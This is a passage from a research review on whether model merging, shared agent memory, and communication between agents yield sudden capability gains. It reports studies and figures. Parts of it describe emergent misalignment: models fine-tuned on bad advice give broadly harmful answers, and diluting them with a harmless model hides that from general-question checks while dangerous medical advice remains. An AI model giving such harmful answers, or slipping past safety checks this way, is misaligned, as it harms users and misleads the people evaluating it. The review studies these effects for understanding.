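At the second weight, French training added 0.60 and medical training subtracted 0.40. The average is +0.10, so most of both changes is lost. *TIES-Merging* (2023) introduced a method to avoid this. It first sets each model's smallest changes to zero, which here removes the +0.02 and the −0.02. At each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes and takes the sign of the total, which is positive at the second weight (+0.20). Finally, it averages only the changes with that sign, multiplies the result by a common factor and adds it to the base.

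With a factor of one, the second weight ends up at 0.80, compared with 0.30 under plain averaging. This keeps the French change at full strength but discards the medical change at that weight, even if the medical model depended on it. On one small language model, leaving out any single step lowered the score from 74.5 to between 72.0 and 73.1.

Models without a common base usually can't be averaged like this, because the order of the units inside a network is arbitrary. Suppose the first unit in one network responds to dates and the second to names, while a separately trained network works equally well with the two reversed. In their average, both units respond half to dates and half to names, so the later layers can no longer separate dates from names. Copies of one base start with their units in the same order. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that fine-tuning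 leaves them close together in weight space, so the points between them tend to be working models too.

Researchers are trying to remove this restriction by reordering one network's units to match the other's before averaging. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) builds on a 2022 conjecture that, after the right reordering, a straight path of low error connects independently trained networks. It also mentions a 2026 result that, for very wide networks, recalibrating output confidence may be enough without reordering. The language-model experiments below all used models with a common base, so they are poor evidence about merging rival companies' models.

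### A skill that merging could not recreate

Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, compared merging with joint training by testing models on a skill that none had been trained for, extracting a secret word from a model fine-tuned to conceal it. They used "activation oracles", which are language models trained to read the numbers another model computes internally and answer questions about them. One parent of the merged oracle had learned to answer yes-or-no questions about these numbers, and the second had learned to answer questions about the instructions given to the model being read. A third oracle had learned both tasks together.

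The jointly trained oracle found the secret word 23.7 percent of the time, while neither parent exceeded 9.5 percent. Zhou and Rodolà merged the parents in many proportions and by several methods, including TIES. Every merge scored between 6.2 and 12.6 percent. The best one, an equal mix, kept 84 percent of the joint oracle's trained ability to classify (counting only performance above chance) but only 53 percent of its ability to find secret words.

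Even the best merge does not pass the reach test. If the two parents never succeeded on the same prompt, one attempt from each would find the word up to 19 percent of the time, given a way to check the guesses. No merge reached that rate. The joint oracle exceeds even this generous limit, so its skill is superadditive, meaning that the combination has more skill than the parts account for.

Zhou and Rodolà explain this geometrically. If the base model is a point on a tabletop, each parent's change is an arrow drawn on the table from that point. Stretching, shrinking and adding the two arrows can lead anywhere on the tabletop but never above it. The researchers calculated which combination of the parents' changes came closest to the joint oracle's change. In the two model families they measured, the closest combination captured only 37 and 30 percent of the joint change's squared length, and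 no combination could produce the remaining 63 and 70 percent. On the tabletop, this corresponds to the joint oracle's arrow rising at an angle of 53 or 57 degrees.

Choosing separate factors for each part of the network raised the captured share only to 40 and 33 percent. The merges failed because much of what the joint oracle had learned was in neither parent. The parents' weight changes were almost at right angles to each other, so they didn't cancel out. TIES treats every weight separately, so its result can lie outside the plane spanned by the parents' changes, but nothing guides it toward the joint oracle.

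The researchers then put the missing part back a little at a time. Accuracy rose from 9.7 percent with none of it to 23.7 percent with all of it and stayed within 1.4 points of a straight line, so on the shape test this skill has no threshold. When they added only the missing part to the base model, the model scored zero on every secret word. Restoring the missing part isn't a shortcut, because it has to be taken from a jointly trained model, and anyone with that model doesn't need the merge.

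This result covers one skill, and the merged models were low-rank adapters. An adapter leaves the base model frozen and adds the product of two thin tables to each large table of weights. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, a rank-16 adapter trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Merging models in which every weight has changed might work better, but Zhou and Rodolà didn't test that.

### Harm that outlasts its warning sign

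Zhou and Rodolà's other experiments were on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad advice starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They merged a model trained on bad medical advice with one trained on risky financial advice. Both models were broadly misaligned despite their different training, and the merged model kept 83 to 96 percent of that misalignment in every proportion they tried.

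Mixing in a harmless adapter, by contrast, reduced misalignment. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the bad-medical model kept 78 percent of its broad misalignment when the harmless adapter made up a tenth of the mix, 37 percent at three tenths, 10 percent at four tenths and 1 percent at one half. The decline was steep in the middle of this range, but there was no single sudden drop.

The model's harmful medical answers faded more slowly, with 37 percent remaining at a proportion of four tenths. Across four models and seven proportions, the broad misalignment faded significantly more than the narrow harm in 22 of 28 cases, and the narrow harm never faded significantly more than the broad misalignment. Someone who dilutes a suspicious model with a harmless one and checks the result with general questions may therefore find nothing wrong, even though its medical advice is still dangerous.

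This pattern had exceptions. With one strongly aligned partner, merged at its natural strength, a 10 percent share removed both kinds of harm. A language model graded all the answers, though a human who checked 62 of them agreed with it on 90 percent.

### Merged models that beat both parents

In *Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs*, Ueda, Portet and colleagues (2025) merged whole models rather than adapters and reported abilities that the parent models lacked. They started with three public models derived from Llama-3-8B, one each for finance, mathematics and Japanese. They first merged each specialist with the base model to restore general knowledge the specialist had lost in training. Then they merged the finance and mathematics models and tested the result on 18 financial tasks.

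The best merge averaged 38.9, against 36.5 for its finance parent and 27.4 for its mathematics parent. Two of the merges also passed a harder test, beating the better parent's score on each task by about two points on average. The researchers reported the best of nine settings for every merge and for the parents, so part of that margin may be luck in the choice of setting.

Their evidence for a new ability is a question about how much one type of investment result in a company's accounts would have changed between 2017 and 2018 if the 2018 figure had been $20 million. The accounts show a loss of $46 million for 2017, so the answer, in millions, is 20 − (−46) = 66. The finance model took a figure from the wrong row and answered 5. The mathematics model wrote about numbers that weren't in the table. The merged model answered 66, but its working was inconsistent. It first described the −46 as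 a change between 2016 and 2017, then used it as the 2017 figure.

On the next question, the merged model failed at a calculation the mathematics model could do. The mathematics model correctly worked out that revenue had grown 79.5 percent, from $1,114 million to $2,000 million. The merged model rescaled the earlier figure for no reason and answered 0.81 percent.

Ueda and colleagues work through only this one question that the merged model solved and neither parent could. It comes from a task with 200 questions, and they don't report how many others there were. One such question is very weak evidence of a new ability. Suppose three unrelated models each solve a random 20 percent of the 200 questions. The first two will both fail on about 128, and the third will solve about 26 of those without being any better than they are. To demonstrate a new ability, the researchers would need to show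 that the merged model solves more of the questions both parents failed than the parents would on a second attempt.

Even a well-established gain could be a recombination of old skills. Suppose a question requires reading a table and then calculating correctly. The finance model reads correctly 90 percent of the time and calculates correctly 10 percent of the time, and the mathematics model has the reverse rates. If the two steps are independent, each model solves 9 percent of the questions. A merged model that averages their abilities gets each step right half the time and solves 25 percent, more than the two original scores added together, even though it reads worse than the finance model and calculates worse than the mathematics model. The gain appears because an answer counts only if both steps are correct, much as exact-match scoring made GPT-3's arithmetic seem to improve suddenly.

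The best-known success in merging, *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), fits this pattern. It combined a Japanese language model with two English mathematics models and tested the result on school mathematics problems in Japanese. An answer counted only if the number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. The parents scored 9.6, 18.4 and 30.0 percent, and the merged model scored 52.0 percent. The parent that scored 18.4 percent solves 83.2 percent of such problems in English, so the mathematical skill already existed and the merge made part of it available in Japanese. On some of the problems that a related merge fixed, the English parent had reasoned correctly but answered in the wrong language.

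Recombination can still be very useful to users. The merged model had seven billion weights and outscored three models with 70 billion each, which scored between 13.6 and 18.0 percent. That is a striking gain on the size test, but converting it into years would require a record of earlier scores on the same benchmark. The merged model also outscored each parent fine-tuned on the 1,069 practice problems that had guided the merging. The best fine-tuned parent scored 43.2 percent. The researchers couldn't compare merging with joint training because the parents' training data was not public.

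Merging the same three parents can also easily fail. With standard settings, TIES produced a model that scored 4.4 percent, worse than any parent. A variant that first deletes some of the changes at random scored 35.2 percent, and the 52.0 percent result came from the same variant after an automated search through 1,000 trials. A developer who had tried only the first merge would have concluded that these models didn't combine. This is a form of overhang, since the models were already public and only a good way to merge them was missing.

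Merging has also had a positive result with adapters, where Zhou and Rodolà found a limit. *LoRA Soups* (2024) merged an adapter for mathematics with one for writing code, and the gain on problems that need both skills was larger than the two separate gains combined. Merging also worked better than training on a mixture of the two data sets. The two findings are compatible if the success of a merge depends on what the parents already have. Mathematics and coding were each strong in one of the parents, whereas both oracles were weak at finding secret words, and most of what joint training had added was in neither of them.

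A comparison of software agents found no such gain. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, trained one copy of a small Qwen model on easy tasks in a simulated set of phone and web apps, a second copy on medium tasks and a third on both. The first two copies completed 12.5 and 13.7 percent of 168 test tasks, two merges of those copies completed 14.3 and 15.5 percent, and the third copy completed 16.1 percent. With so few tasks, these differences could all be due to chance.

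The models differed on a finer score that gives partial credit for unfinished tasks. The specialists averaged 0.379 and 0.523, and the merged models scored 0.446 and 0.459, close to the specialists' midpoint of 0.451. Picking the better specialist for each task would have given 0.581, more than even the joint model's 0.539. Here merging averaged the specialists' competence, and it fails the reach test. The choice of merging method made little difference. Where both specialists had changed a weight, they had moved it in the same direction 52 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance, so TIES had little basis for choosing between the directions.

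### Six experts in one product

Cohere used merging to build a commercial model with 111 billion weights. *Command A* (2025) describes how separate teams trained six experts from the same starting model. The experts covered code, safety, mathematics, many languages, answering from retrieved documents, and general work with long texts. Cohere merged the six, used the result as the starting point for six new experts, and merged those. It used a simple weighted average, with factors that staff found by trial and error, and more complex methods brought no significant improvement.

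On average the merged model scored 1.8 percent below the experts, and most of its scores were within 2.5 percent of the best expert's. Having one model do the work of six is a considerable engineering achievement, but it came with a small loss of capability rather than a jump. Anyone with enough memory to run all six experts could do slightly better by sending each question to the right one. A short round of further training then raised many scores to the experts' level or higher. Cohere suggests that merging leaves the skills slightly misaligned with one another, and that a few small adjustments let the model use them fully. If so, testing a freshly merged model can underestimate how well it will perform after a little more training.

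Cohere also found that consistency among the experts mattered more than making each one as good as possible. Small differences in style or formatting were enough to cause conflicts between them, so Cohere trained every expert on some material from the other fields. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), language experts trained for 2,048 steps averaged 81.9 percent on their own tasks, compared with 78.2 percent after 256 steps. But merges of the longer-trained experts were at least 2.4 percent less accurate with every merging method, so the experts' scores don't reliably predict the merged model's.

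### How gains change with the number of models

If merging two models gives a modest gain, merging many might still reach a point where performance takes off. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, looked at this on a large scale. They trained experts in nine fields, five of them in mathematics, three in science and one in programming. They did this for base models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights and evaluated 10,866 merged models. Their measure was loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token of unfamiliar text. On average, the loss after merging k experts followed

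loss = floor + A ÷ (k + s)

where s is a small correction. Both the floor and A tend to be smaller for larger models. If s is zero, merging two experts halves the distance to the floor that a single expert leaves, three experts cut it to a third and nine to a ninth. In the measurements, five experts brought 85 percent of the improvement that all nine did, and six brought 90 percent.

The curve has this shape for the same reason that averaging repeated measurements reduces error. Each expert's change has a part useful in all fields and a part specific to its own. Averaging k changes keeps the common part and shrinks the variance of the rest in proportion to 1/k. The choice of merging method matters less as experts are added, and with eight experts the four methods tested were within about 2 percent of each other.

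This curve shows no sign of a jump on the shape test. Wang, Gu and colleagues could predict the whole curve from merges of one, two and four experts. The pattern also held for other model families and for a pool of 16 fields. Benchmark scores were noisier and leveled off even sooner, after about three experts. *Why Do More Experts Fail?* (2025) mathematically derives both the diminishing returns from adding low-rank adapters and a point at which it makes sense to stop.

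Outside this controlled setting, adding another model can lower a merged model's score. When Ueda and colleagues added the Japanese specialist to their merge of finance and mathematics, the average score fell from 38.9 to 37.8 with simple addition of the weight changes, and from 38.4 to 31.6 with TIES. The Japanese mathematics merge was less sensitive to additions. Its score fell from 50.0 to 48.4 percent with four irrelevant models added, such as one for biomedicine and one for Spanish, and to 40.8 percent with eight.

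The smooth curve doesn't rule out a jump from one particular pair of models, because it averages over many possible selections of experts, and individual selections varied considerably. If one pair among the nine experts combined as well as the Japanese and mathematics models did, the average could hide it. Loss is also measured on each token separately, so it would barely reflect a gain on problems that need two skills at once.

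## Experiments on shared memory

A shared memory store works between almost any models because they exchange text through it, whereas merging models requires compatible weights, usually from copies of one base model. Adding a store also doesn't change the models' weights, so an operator can attach one to agents that are already running.

### How a memory store works

*Agent KB* (Tang, Qin et al., 2025) gives an example from protein chemistry. An agent had to measure the distance between two atoms listed in a data file. It used the first two lines that looked like atoms, but these described the surrounding solvent, so its answer of 0.961 ångströms was wrong. An agent with access to lessons from earlier tasks skipped the solvent lines, compared its result with known bond lengths and gave the correct answer, 1.456 ångströms.

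Such lessons usually come from a language model that summarizes each finished attempt. *ReasoningBank* (2025) draws them from failures as well as successes. *XferAgent* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) labels every entry as a success or a failure, and a failure entry describes the strategy that failed or the check that was missing rather than the wrong answer. Other systems keep the raw record. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2026) cuts each successful run into five-step pieces and saves those.

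Agents rarely word the same lesson in the same way, so the store has to combine duplicates. Software converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In a case from *Marginal Advantage Accumulation for Memory-Driven Agent Self-Evolution* (2026), three wordings of the advice to try the next container had similarity scores of 0.86 to 0.91, above the system's threshold of 0.85, so the system combined them. None of the three would have had enough evidence to enter the memory alone.

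A pool for many agents also needs a rule for what to admit. *MemCo* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first removes local details. The location of a kettle stays in one agent's own memory, while the procedure of filling something and then heating it can go into the pool. *MemCo* then scores each lesson by the lower end of a confidence range for the share of episodes that support it, and admits lessons that score at least 0.35. A lesson that worked in its only trial scores 0.27, as does one that worked in five trials out of ten, so both stay out. A lesson that worked in two trials out of two scores 0.43 and gets in. When the researchers scored lessons by the share itself, the pool grew from 426 to 736 entries and accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points.

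Retrieval again uses embeddings. Kim and colleagues search with the task description, the agent's last five steps and its current observation. The search finds 20 moments when earlier agents were in a similar position, and a second program, trained to predict which entries help, picks one. The agent then receives the five steps that the earlier agent took next. *G-Memory* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) finds similar past tasks and follows links from them to general lessons and to shortened transcripts of how a team solved them. Each team member gets a selection suited to its role.

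An instance can ignore the memory entries that the harness puts into its context. In 55 test episodes of *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the retrieved text included the correct, current value, but the agents acted on it in only 30 of them.

### Private notes and common pools

An agent's private memory can make a large difference without connecting it to other agents. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test with interdependent tasks in which completion fell from over 80 percent to about 45 percent when researchers replaced an active memory with a long context. To measure what connection adds, an experiment therefore has to compare private memory with a memory that several agents fill, on the same tasks.

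Many of the best-known results don't test the effect of connecting separate memories. ReasoningBank improves an agent with lessons from that agent's own past. G-Memory raised success on simulated physical tasks by up to 20.89 percent, but it did so by adding a memory to a team of agents that had none.

Agent KB pools experience from about 7,500 tasks in four collections into one store. On 165 questions from GAIA, a test of research tasks that take several steps and tools, GPT-4.1 scored 55.2 percent in one attempt without the store and 73.9 percent in the best of three attempts with Agent KB's strongest configuration. Three attempts without the store reached 68.5 percent, so retries account for 13.3 of the 18.8 points gained. The remaining 5.5 points come from the store combined with other refinements, such as corrections to the format of answers. On a test of repairing real software, o3-mini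 improved from 23.0 to 31.7 percent, but there too the agent with the store could revise its first attempt.

Kim and colleagues built the most varied pool, with entries from more than 30 models. On 274 simulated household tasks, average success rose from 47.1 percent without the pool to 55.1 percent with plain similarity search and 64.3 percent with the best trained ranking. On 88 web tasks, it rose from 18.2 to 20.5 percent, a gain of two tasks. They didn't test private memory, so the gains might come from having any experience at all, shared or not. Three contributors supplied 98.6 percent of the household entries, but 31.8 percent of the entries that agents retrieved came from the other 31 contributors, which suggests that variety helped.

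*Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of sharing. Its agents repeatedly improve their own workflows and use of tools, either individually or in groups that share what they learn. The groups did substantially better with the same number of agents, so the difference isn't due to extra agents. The agents mostly pass on improvements to the harness rather than knowledge about particular tasks.

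### What pooling adds to private memory

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest comparison of private and shared memory in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*. They simulated 20 users, each with an agent, and tested the agents on 252 tasks using recorded pages from real websites. The practice examples for each website belonged to one user and the test tasks to another, so an agent's private memory never covered the website it was tested on. Agents with memory could retrieve five entries, whether or not they had access to the shared pool. Across four models, private memory raised the share of correct steps by an average of 7.3 points, and adding the shared pool raised it by another 3.2.

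The researchers then redistributed the practice examples. When users had experience of the right website for about half of their tasks, the pool's benefit for one of the models shrank from 4.1 points to 1.3. When they had it for nearly all of their tasks, the benefit disappeared (−0.1). The pool therefore helped by supplying missing experience. This agrees with the theoretical point that one agent with all the observations does at least as well as a team.

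Liao and colleagues found a larger effect. They had four agents practice on different parts of the household benchmark that Kim and colleagues used, then tested them in rooms with unfamiliar layouts. The agents succeeded 89.6 percent of the time with private memory alone, 97.1 percent with the shared pool alone and 97.9 percent with both. Adding the pool to private memory cut failures by about four fifths, from 10.4 to 2.1 percent, on a benchmark where scores were already close to the maximum.

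Li and colleagues' result on GAIA is less certain. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 145 of 301 tasks without memory, 141 with private memory, 153 with the pool and 157 with both. With this many tasks, the 12-task difference between using no memory and using both could easily be chance. Five rival memory systems, including Agent KB, scored below the model without memory.

In *CoMem*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested teams whose members had private memories, a shared pool or both. The table shows their results for one way of organizing the team, next to those of the other three studies. Figures are percentages of tasks solved, or of correct steps in the web tests. Liao and colleagues' figure for no memory comes from a separate set of runs.

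| Study and test | Model | No memory | Private only | Pool only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, web | Qwen 3.6-27B | 36.9 | 43.1 | – | 47.2 |
| Hu and colleagues, web | DeepSeek v4-flash | 36.8 | 44.2 | – | 48.0 |
| Hu and colleagues, web | Gemma 4-26B | 32.2 | 40.7 | – | 43.1 |
| Hu and colleagues, web | Gemini 3 Flash | 38.1 | 45.3 | – | 47.6 |
| Liao and colleagues, household | Qwen3-32B | 79.7 | 89.6 | 97.1 | 97.9 |
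| Li and colleagues, research | GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.2 | 46.8 | 50.8 | 52.2 |
| Yu and colleagues, household | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.1 | 83.6 | 85.1 | 88.8 |
| Yu and colleagues, planning | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69.5 | 62.4 | 65.1 | 74.4 |

In the last row, either memory alone lowers the score and the two together raise it. This apparent superadditivity depends on how long agents keep unused private entries. Yu and colleagues tried six limits, and the planning score ranged from 66.2 to 74.4 percent, with an average of 70.2, barely above the score without memory. On the household tasks, the average over the six limits was 85.3, so that gain depends less on the limit chosen.

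Adding a shared pool to private memory raised scores by two to 12 points in these experiments, which is useful but doesn't resemble a jump. Some systems also do worse with shared memory. In *EpiCon* (2026), two agent systems each built a memory for reading documents and then let the other add to it. The weaker system's score rose from 52.3 to 65.9, while the score of the stronger one, Codex, fell from 63.4 to 58.9. A pool can also be more useful than everything its contributors noticed separately. *MemCollab* (2026) compared different models' attempts at the same task and drew lessons from the differences. These lessons helped more than those drawn from a single agent's own attempts.

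### How performance changes with the size of the store

Most of the published curves rise steadily. In *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* (2026), accuracy on a question-answering test rose from 37.8 to 52.4 percent as the agent drew lessons from more tasks, up to 1,000, and it hadn't leveled off by then. Kim and colleagues' household score rose at every step as they enlarged the pool from a tenth of its entries to all of them. Li and colleagues tested pools filled by two, four and eight agents and measured 40.4, 47.2 and 55.0 percent, a gain of seven to eight points per doubling. The amount of experience doubled along with the number of agents, so either could have caused the gain.

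The curve that looks most like a threshold comes from *Hybrid Self-evolving Structured Memory for GUI Agents* (2026), which tested agents that operate software through its screen. On one group of tasks, success depended on the number of stored runs as follows:

| Stored runs | Success |
|---|---|
| 500 | 19.5% |
| 1,000 | 31.7% |
| 2,000 | 63.4% |
| 5,000 | 65.9% |
| 8,000 | 63.4% |

Success rises nearly linearly up to 2,000 runs and then levels off. It gained 2.4 points per hundred added runs before 1,000 and 3.2 points between 1,000 and 2,000. Success doubles over that second interval, but the rise looks abrupt mainly because the number of runs doubles too. An operator who went from 500 entries to 5,000 in one step would still see success more than triple.

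*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes an explanation for smooth growth. Some lessons are in demand all the time and most are needed rarely. If demand for the i-th most popular lesson is proportional to i^(−s), with s above 1, and the store holds the K most popular ones, then

share of demand not covered ∝ K^(−(s − 1))

When s is 1.5, a store must quadruple in size to halve the uncovered share. The hypothesis also includes limits on what an agent can store and read, and the scarcest resource determines where the curve flattens.

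Adding experiences to a memory store can also lower an agent's success rate. In *Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning* (2026), the success rate was 46.8 percent with 20 stored experiences, 43.2 percent with 30 and 48.0 percent with 50. The experiences added after the twentieth came mostly from very similar tasks, and an agent that retrieved only two entries sometimes missed the best one. Retrieving a different number of entries brought the success rate at 30 back to 46.8 percent. A researcher who had measured only at 30 and 50 might have mistaken the recovery from 43.2 to 48.0 percent for a sudden improvement.

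Hu and colleagues show that the number of entries in a shared memory can matter little. On a coding test, they compared a pool that an editing program kept concise with one that only accumulated entries. On one of three sets of tasks, the concise pool ended up with a single entry and scored 71.7, while the other had 493 entries and scored 68.6. *Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found that a store condensed to an intermediate size beat the full one. The number of agents doesn't reliably predict performance either. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, found that small teams with a well-designed memory could outperform larger teams over time.

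All of these curves describe stores that grew from nothing. A jump seems more likely from joining two large existing stores, but no published study appears to have done this with stores that separate groups of agents had built over a long time. *MemRL* (2026) came closest, combining a finished memory for operating-system tasks with one for database tasks. Success on the database tasks stayed at 96.0 percent, and success on the operating-system tasks went from 78.8 to 78.4 percent. Each memory already covered its own field and the tests didn't require both, so the experiment shows that joining them did no harm but not whether it can help.

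Under the pooling model, a better test might find a large gain from joining two stores. Suppose each store holds a random 60 percent of the lessons in a field, and a task requires five particular lessons. Each store alone has all five for 8 percent of such tasks. Together they hold 84 percent of the lessons and have all five for 42 percent of the tasks. If both stores mainly hold the same popular lessons, as the demand model implies, joining them would add much less.

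### Wrong, stale and irrelevant entries

A memory entry can be false when an agent writes it, become false later, or be true but unsuited to the current task. In an example of the last problem from *SHIELDA* (2025), a catalog of agent failures, an agent navigating city traffic reused a memory from a driving simulation and broke safety rules.

Outdated entries clearly reduce the benefit of memory. *Experience Rot* (2026) set tasks that agents could complete only with experience from an earlier task, and stored that experience in four forms: in the conversation, in a memory file, as retrieved entries, or as a reusable program with a note. In all four, valid experience made the task possible, but much of that gain was lost when the experience was outdated. The agents still got the content right, such as which participants to include, in 95 to 100 percent of their first attempts to write it.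 Agents that had used a tool more often also relied more on what they remembered about it.

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a similar error in a video game whose horizontal controls reverse between levels. All three runs of Claude Opus 5 assumed that the controls they had learned in level four would work the same way in level five, where they were reversed. One run corrected this, then applied the correction in level six, where the controls had switched back, and had to return to its original belief. An agent can't discover such an error from its notes on the first task, because the belief is true there.

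Entries from other fields can mislead even when they are accurate. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) examined programming tasks that agents solved without memories and failed with them. Some agents had followed an entry that resembled the task only on the surface. Others had run a remembered check, taken the result as proof and missed part of the specification. Careful selection prevents some of this. When Liao and colleagues inserted five private and five pooled entries at every decision, success was 10.7 points lower in familiar layouts and 16.1 points lower in unfamiliar ones than with their full system, which inserted less.

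The benefits of a pool depend heavily on who fills it. When Hu and colleagues replaced human demonstrations with agents' own, less reliable attempts, agents with the pool lost 5.9 points and agents with private memory lost only 1.5. But the private memories had no experience of the right website to begin with. Letting agents see other users' preferences also did harm. On the coding test, it lowered Gemma's score from 57.6 with a pool of procedures alone to 50.1. Some agents applied the wrong person's preferences even though every entry had a label showing its source and the instructions forbade this.

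Deliberately corrupting memory entries has had milder effects. In *When Does Memory Help?*, outdated entries caused statistically significant harm in only one of the memory systems, and contradictory or irrelevant entries had small effects that could be due to chance. But when a language model wrote entries automatically, it accepted corrupted records that a rigid pattern-matching program had rejected.

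A false entry in a private memory misleads one agent, but in a shared pool it can mislead all of them on the same task. Kerner (2026) raises this problem in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team*, about a product that gives a whole team's agents the same chat history, code and documents. Pooling can therefore make agents' failures more correlated even as it raises each agent's chance of success, so running ten agents and keeping the best result offers less protection against failure.

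### Passing internal states instead of text

Models that communicate through text share only a small part of what they compute. As a model processes text, it calculates two lists of numbers for every token at each layer, a key and a value. When it processes later tokens, it uses the keys to find relevant earlier ones and the values to get information from them. The model saves the keys and values in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token. If one instance passes its cache to another instance of the same model, the second can continue as if it had processed the text itself.

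Different models arrange the numbers in their caches differently, so one model's cache has to be translated before another can use it. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) trains a neural network to convert one model's cache and fuse it with another's. Across the tasks and pairs of models it tested, this was more accurate and more efficient than exchanging text. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) passes internal states between agents without extra training, and reports better accuracy, fewer tokens and faster output than text-based teams or single models.

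*Think Before You Speak* (2026) found that even a simple weighted average of the two models' caches can work when the models differ in size. It raised the receiving model's accuracy by up to 8.6 points, and small models gained more from large ones than large ones did from small. The receiver also began its answer up to 12.2 times sooner than when the models exchanged text, a speedup that matters most for teams that pass many messages.

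The meaning of such a gain depends on whether the receiving model has already seen the source material. If it has, the sender's cache can only save it some processing; otherwise, the cache also has to convey the content. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) tested both conditions, using a converter trained first to reproduce the cache that the receiver would have computed and then to produce good answers. When the receiver had the source, this method beat text on all three benchmarks it had been trained for, in all six pairs of models. When the receiver didn't have the source, the method beat both text and Cache-to-Cache in 33 of 36 combinations of task and model pair.

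These methods require access to both models' internals, which an ordinary text interface doesn't provide. A stored cache also works only with the weights that produced it, or with weights for which someone has trained a converter. Written notes remain readable when a developer replaces the model, so text is better for memory that has to last for months, and caches are better for instances working at the same time.

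## Experiments on communication between running instances

A memory store mainly helps agents that come later. Agents that run at the same time can also message each other, so one agent's discovery can redirect the others while they are still working on the problem. In experiments, some teams of communicating agents have solved problems that isolated agents never solved, and others have done worse than one agent with the same budget.

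### Identical agents with a shared directory

The most favorable results come from Park and colleagues, whose teams had no manager and no assigned roles. Every agent had the same model, tools and instructions, but its own context and a private working folder. The agents shared a directory where they kept a log of findings, a record of scores and a list of failed ideas. They first raced to create numbered folders, and each then had to declare an approach that no agent with a lower number had taken. Agents were instructed to stay with their own approach unless another had clearly beaten it on a measured result, and even then to keep one real difference.

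The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 public games played on a grid. The games come without instructions, so players have to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. Each game has six to ten levels, and an agent could take up to five times as many actions on a level as a human baseline. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely finishes any of these games alone, though newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now do so easily. The researchers ran 64 solo trials per game, 20 trials with teams of three and 20 with teams of five. A team solved a game if any member cleared every level. The table shows the percentage of trials that got within a given distance of the end.

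| Levels left | Team of 3 | Best of 3 | Team of 5 | Best of 5 | Best of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 52.8 | 45.4 | 64.1 | 52.8 | 69.5 |
| 3 or fewer | 16.6 | 9.7 | 22.9 | 12.8 | 31.3 |
| 1 or none | 4.8 | 2.6 | 10.0 | 3.7 | 10.2 |
| None (solved) | 4.6 | 1.4 | 8.0 | 2.2 | 8.1 |

Teams of five solved as many games as 33 separate agents, and teams of three solved as many as 13. This equivalence holds only near the end of a game, since the 33 separate agents were clearly more likely than a team of five to get within three levels of the end. The average share of games solved also rose steadily, by roughly two percentage points per added agent, from about 0.5 percent for single agents to 4.6 percent for teams of three and 8.0 percent for teams of five.

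The average hides large differences between games. Only four of the 25 produced any success for teams of five:

| Game | Solo successes in 64 trials | Best of 5 | Team of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP85 | 0 | 0% | 65% |
| FT09 | 6 | 39.9% | 100% |
| AR25 | 1 | 7.8% | 20% |
| SB26 | 1 | 7.8% | 15% |

LP85 and FT09 account for 87 percent of the teams' advantage. LP85 is also the clearest case of connected agents achieving something separate ones could not match. All 64 solo attempts at it failed. Even if the true solo success rate were as high as those failures plausibly allow, five separate agents would succeed only about one time in five, whereas the teams succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. FT09 shows the steepest rise, from 9.4 percent for one agent to 90 percent for a team of three. There are no results for pairs, so it isn't clear how abrupt that rise is.

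The figure of 33 agents depends on very few successful trials. Separate agents never solve LP85, so they can match the team's average only through the other three games. On AR25 and SB26, only one of 64 solo trials succeeded per game, so the best@k formula gives 33 agents a 52 percent chance of solving each. The same calculation would give 21 agents if two trials had succeeded on each game, and no number of separate agents would have been enough if none had.

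Most of the unsolved games stayed unsolved, though some teams got further in them. In 18 games, teams of five reached a higher level on average than the best of five separate agents, and in seven they reached a lower one. The largest gain was 4.3 levels, on LP85, and no loss exceeded 0.85 levels.

### What happens when the budgets match

A team of five can take five times as many actions in a game as a single agent. To check whether the extra actions explained the gain, Park and colleagues allowed a single agent as many actions as a whole team on LP85 and SB26. On LP85, the single agent's success rate peaked at 10 percent on the early levels, while 90 percent of the teams succeeded at level five and 65 percent finished the game. On SB26, the single agent never finished, while 15 percent of the teams did. The researchers chose these two games because communication had helped there, so the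 comparison is weak evidence about the other 23.

The reverse experiment divided one agent's action budget among five agents. No team got past the first level on LP85 or the third on SB26, and in both cases the teams did worse than a single agent with the same total budget. None of the five agents could explore enough to find anything worth communicating, although they could communicate as well as before.

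Teams also need time before the benefits of coordination outweigh its overhead. Separate agents led until each had written about 400,000 tokens, when the teams overtook them. Three separate agents would have needed 3.8 times as many tokens to match the final result of a three-agent team, and five would have needed 4.9 times as many to match a five-agent team. These multiples depend on the same estimates as the figures of 13 and 33 agents, so they are just as uncertain.

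The experiment's schedule slightly favored the teams. The harness made agents that were ahead wait for slower teammates before taking more actions, and they could read and write notes while they waited. Separate agents had no such pauses. The teams' advantage therefore comes from communication under this schedule, and a team whose members run ahead of one another might gain less.

### An idea that passed through three agents

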